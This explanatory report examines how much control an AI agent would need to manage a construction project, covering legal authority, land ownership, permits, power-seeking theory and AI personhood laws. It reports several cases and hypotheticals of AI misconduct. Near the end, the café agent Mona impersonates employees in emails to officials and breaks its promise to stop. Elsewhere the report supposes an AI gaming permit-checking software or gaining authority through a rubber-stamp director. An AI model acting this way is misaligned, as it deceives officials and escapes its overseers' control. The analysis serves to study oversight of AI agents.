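# How Much Control an AI Needs to Manage a Construction Project

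## Who does what in a construction project, and where an AI could fit

Construction managers get designers, lenders, permit officials, suppliers, contractors and crews to do their parts of a building in a workable order. They usually own none of what the project needs. Other people provide the land and money, and a contractor or hire company supplies the cranes. Since 2025, software firms have been selling contractors AI agents for parts of this work. These agents use a language model to take actions in other systems as well as to answer questions. Can an AI deliver a data center, a factory or a housing block without itself holding the land, the money and the machines?

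Human managers routinely run construction projects with limited control, so an AI doing the same can't be ruled out. But the human arrangement relies on licences, insurance and the threat of a lawsuit, which don't constrain software in the same way. A worry specific to AI is that a system capable of running a project might gain more control than its owner meant to give it. Nobody has yet publicly shown an AI running a large building project from start to finish, so for now any answer has to rely on human practice and theory.

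### From site search to handover

A company that wants a data center built is called the owner, the party that the project is built for and that holds title to it. The owner decides roughly how big the building should be, what it may cost and when it has to open, and then looks for a site. A data center needs land with enough electrical power within reach, so the local utility has a say very early. The owner, or someone the owner has authorized, must sign to buy the land.

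Unless the owner pays cash, a lender is also involved. Construction lenders typically pay out a loan in stages and check before each payment that the work has been done. A lender doesn't decide the design, but it can halt construction by withholding the next payment.

An architect and several engineers turn the owner's wishes into drawings and specifications. Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* points out that under the model licensing law for American engineers, the engineer in charge has to control the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. The drawings then go to the permit authority, usually a city or county building department, whose officials decide whether the design meets the code. If they refuse, the owner can redesign, appeal or wait, but neither the owner nor the manager can overrule them.

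How the owner hires builders depends on the project's delivery method. *A primer on project delivery terms* (2025), which the American Institute of Architects (AIA) produced with the Associated General Contractors of America, describes the common methods. In design/bid/build, the architect finishes the drawings, contractors bid on them, and the winner builds, typically for a lump sum. In design/build, one firm designs and builds under a single contract. In construction management at risk, a manager joins during the design phase to advise on cost and schedule, and later takes on the building work as well. The primer distinguishes the methods by who carries contractual responsibility and who can legally bind the owner, much more than by who organizes the daily work.

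On the site, each contractor directs its own crews through foremen and may subcontract parts of the work. Workers keep some decisions whatever the organization chart says. A crane operator, for example, can normally refuse a lift they judge unsafe. When the ground isn't as expected or the drawings are wrong, someone proposes a change order, which alters the work, the price or the schedule, and the owner or an authorized representative approves it. Errors at this stage are expensive because, as ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry* points out, poured concrete can't be undone. At the end, engineers test the systems, the building department inspects the building, the owner accepts it, and the last payments go out.

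The construction manager turns up at nearly every one of these steps and has the last word at hardly any.

### Managers who run projects they do not own

The construction manager's job in its modern form is about sixty years old. Kluenker (2001), in *Risk vs Conflict of Interest*, traces it to changes in the 1960s and 1970s. Architects, afraid of liability, were withdrawing from the site. Contractors who had won work with very low bids were making their money back by claiming extra for anything the drawings had left out. Inflation pushed owners to start early and bid the work in phases, so somebody had to coordinate several contractors at once, and owners wanted that person to represent their interests. In the classic arrangement, the owner signs a separate contract with each trade (concrete, steel, drywall and so on), and the manager coordinates all of them, sometimes thirty or more.

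A manager of this kind is the owner's agent. It advises and organizes for a fee, and holds none of the trade contracts. Bricker Graydon's *A comparison of general contracting, construction manager at risk* (2016), a law firm's guide for public owners in Ohio, states that the agent cannot directly enforce the contracts of the firms doing the work, and that any action on those contracts has to come from the owner. If the drywall firm walks off the job, the manager can notice, document and recommend, but the owner sends the notice. The owner also keeps the risk of having to sue the contractors or being sued by them.

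A manager at risk signs the trade contracts and is responsible for the work, usually under a guaranteed maximum price. The manager covers any costs above that price unless the owner has agreed to share them. Because the manager holds the contracts, it can enforce the schedule without going back to the owner each time. In exchange, the owner gets the right to audit the manager's costs. Nebraska DOT's *Construction Manager/General Contractor* describes the state transportation department's version, in which the owner can put some or all of the work out to ordinary bidding, or end the manager's services, if the two sides cannot agree on the maximum price.

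The two are less distinct than their labels suggest. AIA warns that "at risk" sometimes means holding the contracts and sometimes means guaranteeing the price. Kluenker describes a hybrid in which the manager guarantees the price at bid time and holds the trade contracts, but works for a plain fee. He would allow it only if the owner approves the subcontract wording, every bid is open to the owner, and the manager makes nothing on change orders.

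Kluenker argues more broadly that the more risk an owner shifts onto the manager, the further the manager's interests move from the owner's. Even a pure agent may be tempted to work unneeded hours if paid by the hour, or to skimp if paid a lump sum. Kluenker was writing for the association of American construction managers, which built its standards around pure agency, so he could be expected to favor that model somewhat, but the mechanism he describes still seems right.

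An AI manager (the AI system that plans and runs the project day to day, whatever its legal powers) fits the agent's role much more easily than one that involves guaranteeing the price, which requires having something to lose. Even Kluenker's pure agent backs its work with company assets and liability insurance, and the owner has to sue to collect. An AI has neither assets nor insurance, so a company must back its work. The owner then has to watch the incentives created by both that company's fee and whatever objective the AI's developers gave it.

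### Five kinds of control over one transformer

A single purchase can show that "control" covers several different things. The data center needs a large transformer to lower the grid's voltage. Manufacturers build these to order, and the wait can be long enough to determine when the whole building opens. AIA lists the timely purchase of long-lead items among a construction manager's ordinary services, so this is the kind of task an owner would hand to an AI.

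Suppose the owner lets the AI manager place equipment orders of up to $2 million. The AI then has delegated authority, meaning it can act for the owner within stated limits, and the owner can withdraw that permission at any time. A $3 million transformer is over the limit, so the owner's finance director has to approve the order. She has formal authority, the recognized right to make or overrule the decision.

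Now suppose the AI compared the manufacturers, read the quotations and built the schedule, and it reports that an order placed after Friday will delay the opening by six months. The director has no other source of information and four more approvals waiting, so she signs. The AI had most of the real authority, meaning effective influence over what happens, although nobody broke a rule and her signature is on the order. Economists have a formal model of this gap between the right to decide and real authority, and human managers exploit it all the time, usually without bad intent.

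Custody is possession of the money, the credentials or the machine controls, rather than permission to request their use. An AI with the bank login can pay the $3 million price even if that exceeds its limit, although doing so would be a breach. If it can only submit a payment request, a person would have to break the limit for the payment to go through.

Residual control is the right to decide what to do when something happens that the contract does not cover. For example, the factory might offer a substitute unit with a different rating when the purchase agreement doesn't mention substitutes. This right normally comes with ownership.

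Kluenker's agent managing thirty contractors has modest delegated authority, little formal authority and almost no custody, but it may well have a great deal of real authority. So an AI could plausibly run a project on similar terms and still have considerable influence over it.

### What AI agents do on projects now

Current uses are near the bottom of this scale. Samsami cites a 2026 survey with 951 responses, mostly from American construction firms, in which 61 percent were using AI or increasing their investment in it, up from 44 percent a year earlier. The largest category was office and administrative work, at 45 percent, compared with 23 percent for estimating. In a separate worldwide survey of more than 2,200 building professionals, published in 2025, 45 percent reported no AI use, and fewer than 1 percent reported use embedded across their whole organization. The two surveys put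 different questions to different groups, so the gap between their results does not measure growth.

The agents under test are designed for coordination tasks that a project manager's assistant might do. PYMNTS's *Construction Embraces AI Agents, Safety Systems and Robotics as Labor Pressures Mount*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes software that runs on top of a firm's existing systems, reads drawings, tracks requests for information, and flags scheduling conflicts and cost risks. Business Report's *How the building boom is fueling a new wave of AI tools*, which also draws on the *Journal*, lists site logs, safety flags and document summaries as well.

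An AI seems most likely to take on more of the work when the buildings are repetitive. The founder of Surfaice, which sells AI for chain-store construction, told ITPro that about 80 percent of the process is the same from one McDonald's to the next, while two skyscrapers might share 20 percent. The figures are rough and he has a product to sell, but it is believable that chain stores repeat more of the process than skyscrapers do.

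Samsami suggests asking what any agent may read and what it may write, because write access determines how far an error can spread. An agent that reads every invoice but writes nothing can embarrass its owner, while one that can write to the payment system has some custody of the money, even if nobody meant to grant it.

### Why AI safety researchers worry about power

Errors are one reason to care which systems an AI can write to. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would have reason to pursue them. A larger cash reserve, a second crane and a login that needs no approval would help a manager whether it was told to finish by June, minimize cost or keep the neighbors happy. The argument doesn't require malice, or even an odd objective. A long project also gives the manager time to acquire such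 things and use them.

How much this predicts is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea by imagining an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and asking whether it would more often than not do better by pursuing power. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption. He concludes that the claim has some truth in it but may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. On a building site, for example, whether an AI has more power with a large contingency fund or with exclusive use of the only electrical crew in the county depends on what it is trying to do.

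Tarsney also reports the views of two philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them, and Thorstad thinks the existing mathematical theorems show less than claimed. Tarsney himself finds the argument more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI running one data center project is far from that position, so instrumental convergence alone is a weak basis for predicting how it would behave.

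Joe Carlsmith has done the most to say when the worry applies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case in six premises. In a later essay Carlsmith concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and he lists three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power in ways its makers did not intend:

- Agency. The AI can make plans and choose among them, its behavior in the case at hand actually comes from such planning, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
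- Motivation. The AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives. Everything considered, going rogue looks better to the AI than its best alternative.

An AI manager would meet most of the agency conditions more or less by design, since an owner wants a system that plans and follows through. A two-year building project would also largely meet the time-horizon condition; Carlsmith's example of a horizon that is too short is a coding task due in ten minutes. The incentive condition is much less certain, and Carlsmith thinks so too.

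He explains it with an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. She weighs how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. To use invented numbers, staying honest might be worth 60 to her, success 80 (100 less 20 for the lying and stealing), and failure nothing. At even odds the theft is worth 40, so she stays honest, but at a 90 percent chance of success it is worth 72, so she goes ahead with it.

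Her character is the same in both cases, and only the odds changed. Carlsmith calls changing the odds and the available choices "option control", and shaping what the AI cares about "motivation control". Keeping the bank login from an AI manager is option control, which businesses have long used on human staff. He thinks safety in everyday life comes from a mixture of the two, and that debates about AI focus too much on the extremes.

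He also thinks that AIs that fail the conditions altogether, for instance because they handle only short tasks, could still do a lot of useful work, and that splitting an agent into more modular pieces might make it safer. An owner could use one system to compare bids, another to check invoices and a third to update the schedule. Dividing the work this way has a drawback in construction, where problems so often lie in coordination. Samsami cites research in which a substantial share of failures in multi-agent systems arose at the hand-off, where one program accepts another's mistake as fact and nobody is in a position to notice.

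### What a penalty on power would cost

A more direct remedy is a power penalty, a term in the AI's objective that counts against any increase in the AI's own power. Power here means the range of outcomes the AI could bring about for many possible goals, as distinct from what its owner could bring about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis, develops a similar method called attainable utility preservation. The method produced cautious behavior that kept options open in toy grid worlds and in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, but none of these environments included features of a construction project such as suppliers or a payroll.

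Managing construction is largely a matter of gaining the ability to get things done. Each signed supplier, crew on call and working login increases what the manager could do next week. An AI penalized heavily for gaining such abilities might file the paperwork but never order the transformer. If the penalty is light, it orders the transformer but perhaps also keeps a spare line of credit that nobody asked for. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, makes the related point that an AI with too many inhibitions of any kind stops being useful.

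The obvious solution is for the owner to gain power instead of the AI. The AI drafts the order and the finance director signs it, so the new supplier contract belongs to the owner. This works as long as she might refuse. If she signs whatever the AI sends her, the AI can do nearly everything it could have done by signing orders itself, yet a penalty that counts only the AI's accounts, contracts and credentials would barely increase.

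## Land, title and the company that owns the project

Much of the work of acquiring a construction site is reading and writing, which suits an AI manager well. The rest requires someone who can legally own land, prove their identity and sign a deed, and an AI can't currently do any of these. It might still end up deciding what happens to the land, because the legal owner is usually a company, and whoever runs the company decides what it does.

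### Buying the site

Suppose the owner wants 60 acres for its data center. An American purchase usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What an AI can do with information alone | What takes a legal person, an identity check or a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Compare parcels, zoning, flood maps, power lines and past sales | Little, though the utility will want a named applicant before it studies a power connection |
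| Negotiation | Value the site, draft offers, discuss terms with the seller's broker | A buyer able to make a contract, and its signature on anything binding |
| Option to buy | Propose the fee, price and expiry date, and track deadlines | A legal person to hold the option, a signature, and a notary if the option is to go on the public record |
| Checks on title and ground | Read deeds, debts, rights of way and old maps; plan the drilling; compare reports | A licensed surveyor, an environmental professional, and an insurer willing to cover the title |
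| Closing | Check the documents and the figures | Identity checks, authorized signatures, a notary for the deed, and release of the money |
| Registration | Prepare the forms and confirm the entry | A deed naming a legal person, in a form that the county recorder accepts |

The option is probably the step best suited to an AI manager. For a fee, the buyer gets the right to purchase the land at a set price until a set date. For example, the project's owner might pay $100,000 for the right to buy the 60 acres for $12 million within six months. The AI can spend those months checking for reasons not to buy. If the owner decides not to buy, it loses only the fee and the cost of the checks.

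A contract for land generally must be in writing and signed, but American courts have sometimes accepted an exchange of emails as sufficient. An AI that agrees on a price by email and puts a director's name at the bottom might therefore commit the owner before anyone meant to. Human brokers can make the same mistake. The usual protection is to state in every message that nothing binds the buyer until a named person signs the final agreement.

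The title search establishes who owns the land and who else has a claim on it, such as a bank with an unpaid mortgage. An AI can read a century of deeds quickly. Checking the soil is harder because somebody has to drill, and a dozen boreholes on 60 acres leave much of the soil untested. Under federal law, a buyer can become liable for contamination that an earlier owner caused. The main defenses depend on proper inquiries before the purchase, and an environmental professional has to sign the report on those inquiries.

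At closing, the title insurer wants proof that whoever signs for the buyer has the authority to sign, and a bank generally has to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. The transaction therefore involves a named person, but nobody at the closing checks whether that person chose the site or read the soil report.

### The company whose name is on the deed

A large business often sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, solely to own a construction project. This company holds the land, permits, construction contracts and loan. If the project fails, its creditors can usually claim only what the project company owns. Lenders also like the arrangement because they can take over the whole project without separating it from the parent company's other business.

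The shareholders appoint and remove the directors, who run the company and decide who may sign for it. In a limited liability company (LLC), a common form for American projects, the equivalents are members and managers. The lenders take security, meaning claims on the project that they can enforce if the company defaults. They typically get a mortgage on the land, a pledge of the shares, some control over the bank accounts and the right to veto certain actions, such as selling part of the site. After a default they can take the shares and appoint their own directors.

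Lenders usually also want step-in rights, which are contractual rights to take over a project or its contracts when the party running them fails. For example, if the project company stops paying its concrete contractor, the contractor could ordinarily terminate the contract. Under a step-in agreement, the contractor must first warn the lender, who then has some weeks to pay the arrears and take over the contract, or to find another company that will. A lender might also use step-in rights to replace an AI manager.

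An AI could still control the land through the board. A project company might have one director, an employee of the parent who holds the same post at forty other project companies. The AI manager sends him resolutions to exercise the option, give the utility a strip of land for its cables, and refinance the loan. He signs all three, and they bind the company. The AI owns nothing and may be authorized only to draft documents, but its real authority over the site is nearly complete until the director, the shareholders or the lender objects.

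The owner can't replace the director of a Delaware corporation with the AI, because Delaware, where many American companies register, requires corporate directors to be natural persons. Its rules for LLCs are looser. An LLC's manager can be another company, and the members can write nearly any way of making decisions into the operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, took this looseness to its limit in articles he began publishing in 2014. In his scheme, a person forms an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to act as a piece of software determines. The person then resigns, leaving the LLC with no members. The software still isn't a legal person, but the LLC is, so the software can in effect buy land, sign contracts and sue. Bayern claims that some statutes already permit this, although no legislature decided to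 give software rights.

Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, which is 90 days in the uniform act that a number of states follow. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule where the statute makes it only a default. Having two LLCs own each other might also avoid the rule. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that a judge would read the statutes so literally, because the legislators who wrote them did not have such a company in mind.

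That doubt seems reasonable, but the practical obstacles look larger. A company without members would still have to give its bank the name of a human, satisfy a title insurer and find a lender that would lend without a pledge of shares. It would be much easier for an AI to work through a busy director.

### What the state bans cover

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to rule out AI personhood in 12 states since 2022 and four enacted bans, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The count of bans is slightly too high because, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, North Dakota's legislators took the prohibition out of their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's act, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists as Public Chapter 781 of April 2026, also defines the term, but expressly excludes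 AI, algorithms, software and machines.

Utah's ban is broader. *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognizing it in one. The ban also covers land and real property, including the building site. The code's definition of personhood includes the rights of persons other than individuals, so the ban rules out corporate-style as well as human-style status for an AI.

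This changes very little for a building project so far, because AI systems already had no such rights. AI Frontiers expects the main effect to be on judges, who can no longer recognize them. Corporations remain legal persons under the bans, which Liebman criticizes as inconsistent, since a corporation isn't human either. He also cites Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws don't settle whether non-persons can run a corporation. The Utah ban therefore doesn't affect a project company whose director signs whatever the AI sends him. It's unclear whether the ban would stop one of Bayern's companies, because a court would have to decide whether honoring that company's deed means recognizing the software behind it as a person.

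Some newer bills deal with company posts directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager, and would bar recognition of an AI as an entity that can own, control or hold title to property, including real estate and bank accounts. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains much the same prohibitions. Either bill would probably block Bayern's scheme, but it would not affect the busy director, because he is human and his appointment is valid.

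The Ohio bill could also cause trouble for ordinary owners. It would attribute any assets that an AI manages to the person responsible for the AI's development, deployment or operation. If one firm built the AI and another runs it, neither may be the company named on the deed. Another provision would let claimants seek damages from a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI-related subsidiary to avoid paying them. Project companies often have little money of their own, but it would be hard to prove that a parent had underfunded one for that reason.

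Ohio's House Bill 469 had not advanced past committee hearings by July 2026, according to its official record (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). The Alliance for Secure AI testified in favor of the bill. Kentucky may follow with its own bill, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to a plan reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

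Blame-shifting is a fair worry in construction. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid paying to clean up a polluted site by arguing that the AI bought it. Critics mostly object to how permanent the bans are. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date. It suggests a ten-year limit, which would keep liability with humans for now and make legislators reconsider later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is also challenging the Utah law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

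### Contaminated soil and the right to decide

Title matters most when something happens that nobody planned for. For example, six weeks after closing, an excavator hits solvent-soaked soil that the boreholes missed. The seller made no promises about the ground, and the excavation contract sets a price for clean soil only. The project could truck the soil away for $4 million and lose three months. It could seal the soil in place and move the building for $1.5 million, giving up the room for a second hall. Or it could stop and sell. Environmental officials may rule out some of these options, but the project company chooses among the rest because it owns the land and no contract specifies which to take.

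This is residual control, as with the substitute transformer, and the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on it. They argued that because contracts always leave gaps, holding this right also strengthens a party's bargaining position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project would gain $3 million if this excavation firm did the cleanup and $2 million if a different firm did. If the company owns the site, it can hire the different firm, so the two sides are bargaining only over the extra $1 million. An even split of that leaves the company with $2.5 million and the excavation firm with $0.5 million. If the excavation firm owned the site and neither side could proceed alone, an even split of the whole $3 million would leave the company with $1.5 million.

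Expecting a bad split later, people put in less effort now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model this with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns what, then make efforts that no contract can specify, and finally divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the possible groupings. A local manager keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals

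The sum is one-third of its value when all three cooperate, plus one-sixth of its value with only headquarters, plus one-half of its value if the manager works alone with the assets he or she owns.

A manager who owns nothing loses the last term, and with it a reason to work hard. But central ownership can improve coordination. Let λ be the factor by which putting all the assets under headquarters raises the value of a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the original value that a manager could get alone. Central ownership is certain to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. On a building site α must be close to zero, since a quarter of a data center is of little use to anyone, so even a modest gain from coordination favors a single owner.

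Local knowledge can reverse this. Under the model, it is better for the local manager to own the asset if only the manager knows the ground, the crews and the county, and can't pass that knowledge on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken this exception by turning that knowledge into records that headquarters can use.

The model treats AI as a tool, not a party, but some of its reasoning is still relevant to an AI manager. One reason to give a manager a share in ownership is to encourage more effort. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI, whose effort depends mainly on its training and on how much computing the owner pays for, though the firm supplying the AI may still need an incentive. The model also assumes that a physical asset is worth nothing to a group without the knowledge needed to use it. If the borehole logs, the utility's emails and the revised drawings exist only in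 the AI supplier's system, the owner holds title to 60 acres it can't easily build on. An owner can keep its own copies of the records at very little cost. It may also want a soil consultant who reports directly to the director, since otherwise the AI chooses which options he sees.

### Should an AI own anything itself?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, that advanced AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They mean systems that outperform people at most valuable work and pursue goals people don't share. Today a company would own such a system and could switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI and humans would each have reason to attack first.

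In a numerical example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

A treaty between people and the AI wouldn't help, because after a breach nobody would be left to enforce it, but small trades might. A sale without an enforceable contract has the same problem on a smaller scale. Each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, and a side that cheats a performing partner gets 5. If a court makes the cheat pay, cheating brings in only 2, so performing becomes the best choice. After about 1,700 such trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have had from a surprise attack, and it can keep trading. For this to work, the AI needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could take what it earned,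 and the right to sue, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it whenever they wanted better terms.

One weakness of AI managers is that they have nothing to lose. The proposal would partly fix this, because a court can fine an AI that owns something. Salib and Goldstein think only this would make direct legal duties on AIs possible.

The reply is that AI ownership would remove the human owner's check on the AI. If the AI held title to the 60 acres, it would decide what to do about the solvent. The humans could sue under any contract they had, but they could no longer dismiss the AI and keep building on their own land. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the broader worry that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power, though it takes no firm side. AI Frontiers shares the worry but adds that a sufficiently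 powerful AI might do this without legal status.

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could backfire. An AI of moderate power might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared conflict or gained from trade. They would forbid AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from buying political influence, and might require them to log their use of computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation had moved the AI toward being ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet. Letting an AI own a data center would be awkward under such rules, because data centers produce computing power.

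Their argument also offers little reason to give land to the AI managers an owner might hire soon. They say rights make little difference for weak systems that humans can reliably control, and an AI that the owner can simply replace is presumably such a system.

A fine also might not work on an AI as it does on a corporation. AI Frontiers points out that corporate fines work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, and recommends small trials before drawing conclusions. An owner could run one without giving up any land. Where the law allows it, the AI could have a $200,000 account and forfeit money for each false report about the site. If its reports were no more accurate with the account than without it, the case for letting it own land would be even weaker.

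## Permits and the people who must sign for them

Owning the 60 acres doesn't entitle the project company to build on them. Several public bodies must first approve the project, and most require a named person to take responsibility for the application's contents. Because these outside officials can refuse the project even if the company's director signs everything the AI sends him, permits seem like a useful check on an AI manager. But waiting for officials is expensive, and neither the AI nor the owner can end the wait, so an AI with a deadline would have a reason to look for ways to avoid the permit process.

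### From drawings to a certificate of occupancy

Permit steps vary by place. For a site in Los Angeles County, outside any city, the AI manager first checks whether the zoning allows a data center outright. If it doesn't, the owner may need a conditional use permit, which the county can refuse or grant, with or without conditions, after a public hearing.

The kind of approval largely determines whether the project needs an environmental review. The California Environmental Quality Act covers approvals that require an official's judgment, but generally not those in which officials only check drawings against fixed rules. If the project might have significant effects, the county needs an environmental impact report covering matters such as noise, water use and air pollution, which often takes a year or more. The applicant's consultants may use AI to write the draft, but the county must review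 it independently and take responsibility for its conclusions. Opponents then usually have 30 days to sue.

A data center also needs backup generators, typically diesel, which require a permit from the regional air district. If the generators total 50 megawatts or more, the state energy commission gets involved too, though it can exempt projects of up to 100 megawatts from its full licensing process.

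Meanwhile, the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. The study ends in a service agreement rather than a permit, but the effect is similar. If the utility has to build a new substation, the wait for power can be longer than any other step.

The owner, a licensed contractor or an authorized agent of either may apply for the building permit. The county's plan checkers compare the drawings with the building, electrical, mechanical and fire codes and send back corrections, often more than once. Once work starts, inspectors visit at set points, for example to see the reinforcing steel before concrete covers it. After the final inspection, the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, and normally nobody may use the building before then.

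Critical work such as structural welding also needs special inspectors. Under the building code, the owner or the owner's agent hires them, because a contractor shouldn't choose who checks its own welds. This rule may not stop an AI manager that works for the owner from choosing the inspectors for the project it runs.

Sweden has a similar gap, although its system is otherwise different. Anyone can apply for a building permit there, even without owning the land, and the law doesn't reserve the drawings for licensed architects or engineers. It makes the developer responsible for meeting the rules. On larger projects, the developer must also appoint a certified control officer. The municipality gives one clearance before work starts and another before anyone uses the building. An AI could do more of the design in Sweden without a licensed person taking charge of it, but larger projects would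 still need the control officer. That officer must be independent of the builder, which doesn't guarantee independence from the AI that picked them.

### Seals, signatures and false statements

In California, a licensed architect or engineer who prepared or controlled the work has to sign and seal the drawings for a building like this one. An engineer who seals an AI's drawings without that control risks her license, even if the drawings are good.

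It isn't obvious how much checking a licensed professional should do before she seals a set of drawings. Suppose the set has 900 sheets and she spends ten minutes on each. That takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. If the AI then revises a third of the sheets every weekend, she needs another 50 hours each week to keep up. If the AI revises sheets faster than she can check them, her seal loses its value even if the AI never deceives her. An owner can prevent this by limiting how often the drawings may change and requiring the AI to list every change.

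On the permit application, a person must also make statements under penalty of perjury about matters such as the contractor's license and workers' compensation insurance. Perjury normally requires a deliberate falsehood, but California's penal code treats flatly stating something you don't know to be true the same as stating something you know to be false. A director who swears to insurance details he never checked therefore has some reason to worry. The AI can't be guilty of perjury because it isn't a legal person. The firm that supplied it might owe the owner compensation under their contract, but the county will deal with whoever signed.

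Losing the permit is probably a bigger worry for the owner than prosecution. A building official can suspend or revoke a permit based on incorrect information, even if nobody lied. For an owner with a half-finished data center and a construction loan, that would do more harm than most fines.

### AI on both sides of the counter

Much of the work of applying for a permit is making documents agree. The floor area on the form should match the drawings and the traffic study, and each of the plan checker's comments needs an answer that cites the right section of the code. A language model can do a lot of this and redo it each time the design changes, but it can also fill gaps in the file with plausible but wrong information.

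Authorities are using AI too, so far mostly to read documents. PermitAI, from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is for federal environmental reviews. A private data center needs such a review only if a federal agency has to approve or fund part of it, for instance because the project would fill a wetland. The lab has gathered tens of thousands of past review documents for staff to search and built a tool for sorting public comments. Its researchers also tested language models with questions about nine environmental impact statements. The models generally did better when software first retrieved the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. The test measured how well models find answers in a review, which is easier than judging whether the review is sound.

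After the wildfires of January 2025, Los Angeles turned to eCheck, software from the company Archistar that compares designs for rebuilt homes with zoning and building rules. When California's governor announced the tool that April, his office said it could cut a review from weeks or months to hours or days. That was a forecast, and it was about houses, which raise fewer questions of judgment than a data center does.

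Britain's Extract turns scanned planning records and old maps into data that councils can search, a narrower task with a better-documented result. In June 2025 the government reported that trial councils had processed records in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours by hand, and it planned to offer the tool to all English councils by spring 2026. None of the three tools decides applications.

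Reading applications faster may not shorten the queue if they also become cheaper to write. Suppose a corrected set of documents used to cost an applicant $5,000 and an AI can produce one for $50. The applicant can then send in a poor draft, let the plan checker find the mistakes, and pay $50 for a corrected set. Neighbors can use AI to write objections, which officials also have to consider.

Another risk arises when the applicant can use the authority's checking software. An AI manager could run its drawings through the software a thousand times, changing them until they pass. That's usually desirable, but if the software checks that a fire lane is 20 feet wide and doesn't check for a transformer standing in it, an AI that aims only to pass has no reason to move the transformer.

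### The permits for a Stockholm café

One of the few public accounts of an AI applying for permits comes from a café. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, leased premises in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, in charge. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Mona's instructions as basic: try to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona drew up a list of tasks from the lease. The critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

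Mona soon ran into BankID, an electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individual people. Swedes use it to log in to public services and sign documents, and an AI can't get one. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian news report, explains that Mona therefore chose partners that didn't ask for it. It signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices, and it arranged internet service with Bahnhof by email. The business registration and tax filings required BankID, so Mona asked people for help.

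The identity check therefore worked where Mona couldn't avoid it. Elsewhere it pushed Mona toward suppliers with looser procedures, possibly at a higher price. An owner who withholds a credential from an AI should expect a similar result and specify which purchases must wait for a person.

Mona also applied for a permit to put tables outside. In Sweden the police grant permission to use public space, and their online service didn't require BankID. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the application. Mona included a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside the café. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

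Mona had the same trouble with physical facts inside the café. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without working out how the driver would get in, as Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) recounts. Such a mistake is worse in a permit file because officials may rely on a drawing instead of visiting the site. On a data center, the equivalent would be a site plan that shows the generators farther from the neighbors than they are. Requiring a surveyor and a sealed drawing should catch that, provided the surveyor measures the site and doesn't just check the AI's figures.

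A more serious problem arose with the alcohol license, when Mona emailed licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees. PYMNTS reports that Mona expected officials to answer a human name faster, while tportal reports that it expected them to take real people more seriously. Andon Labs told it to stop. According to tportal, Mona promised to stop but soon sent another message under a different colleague's name.

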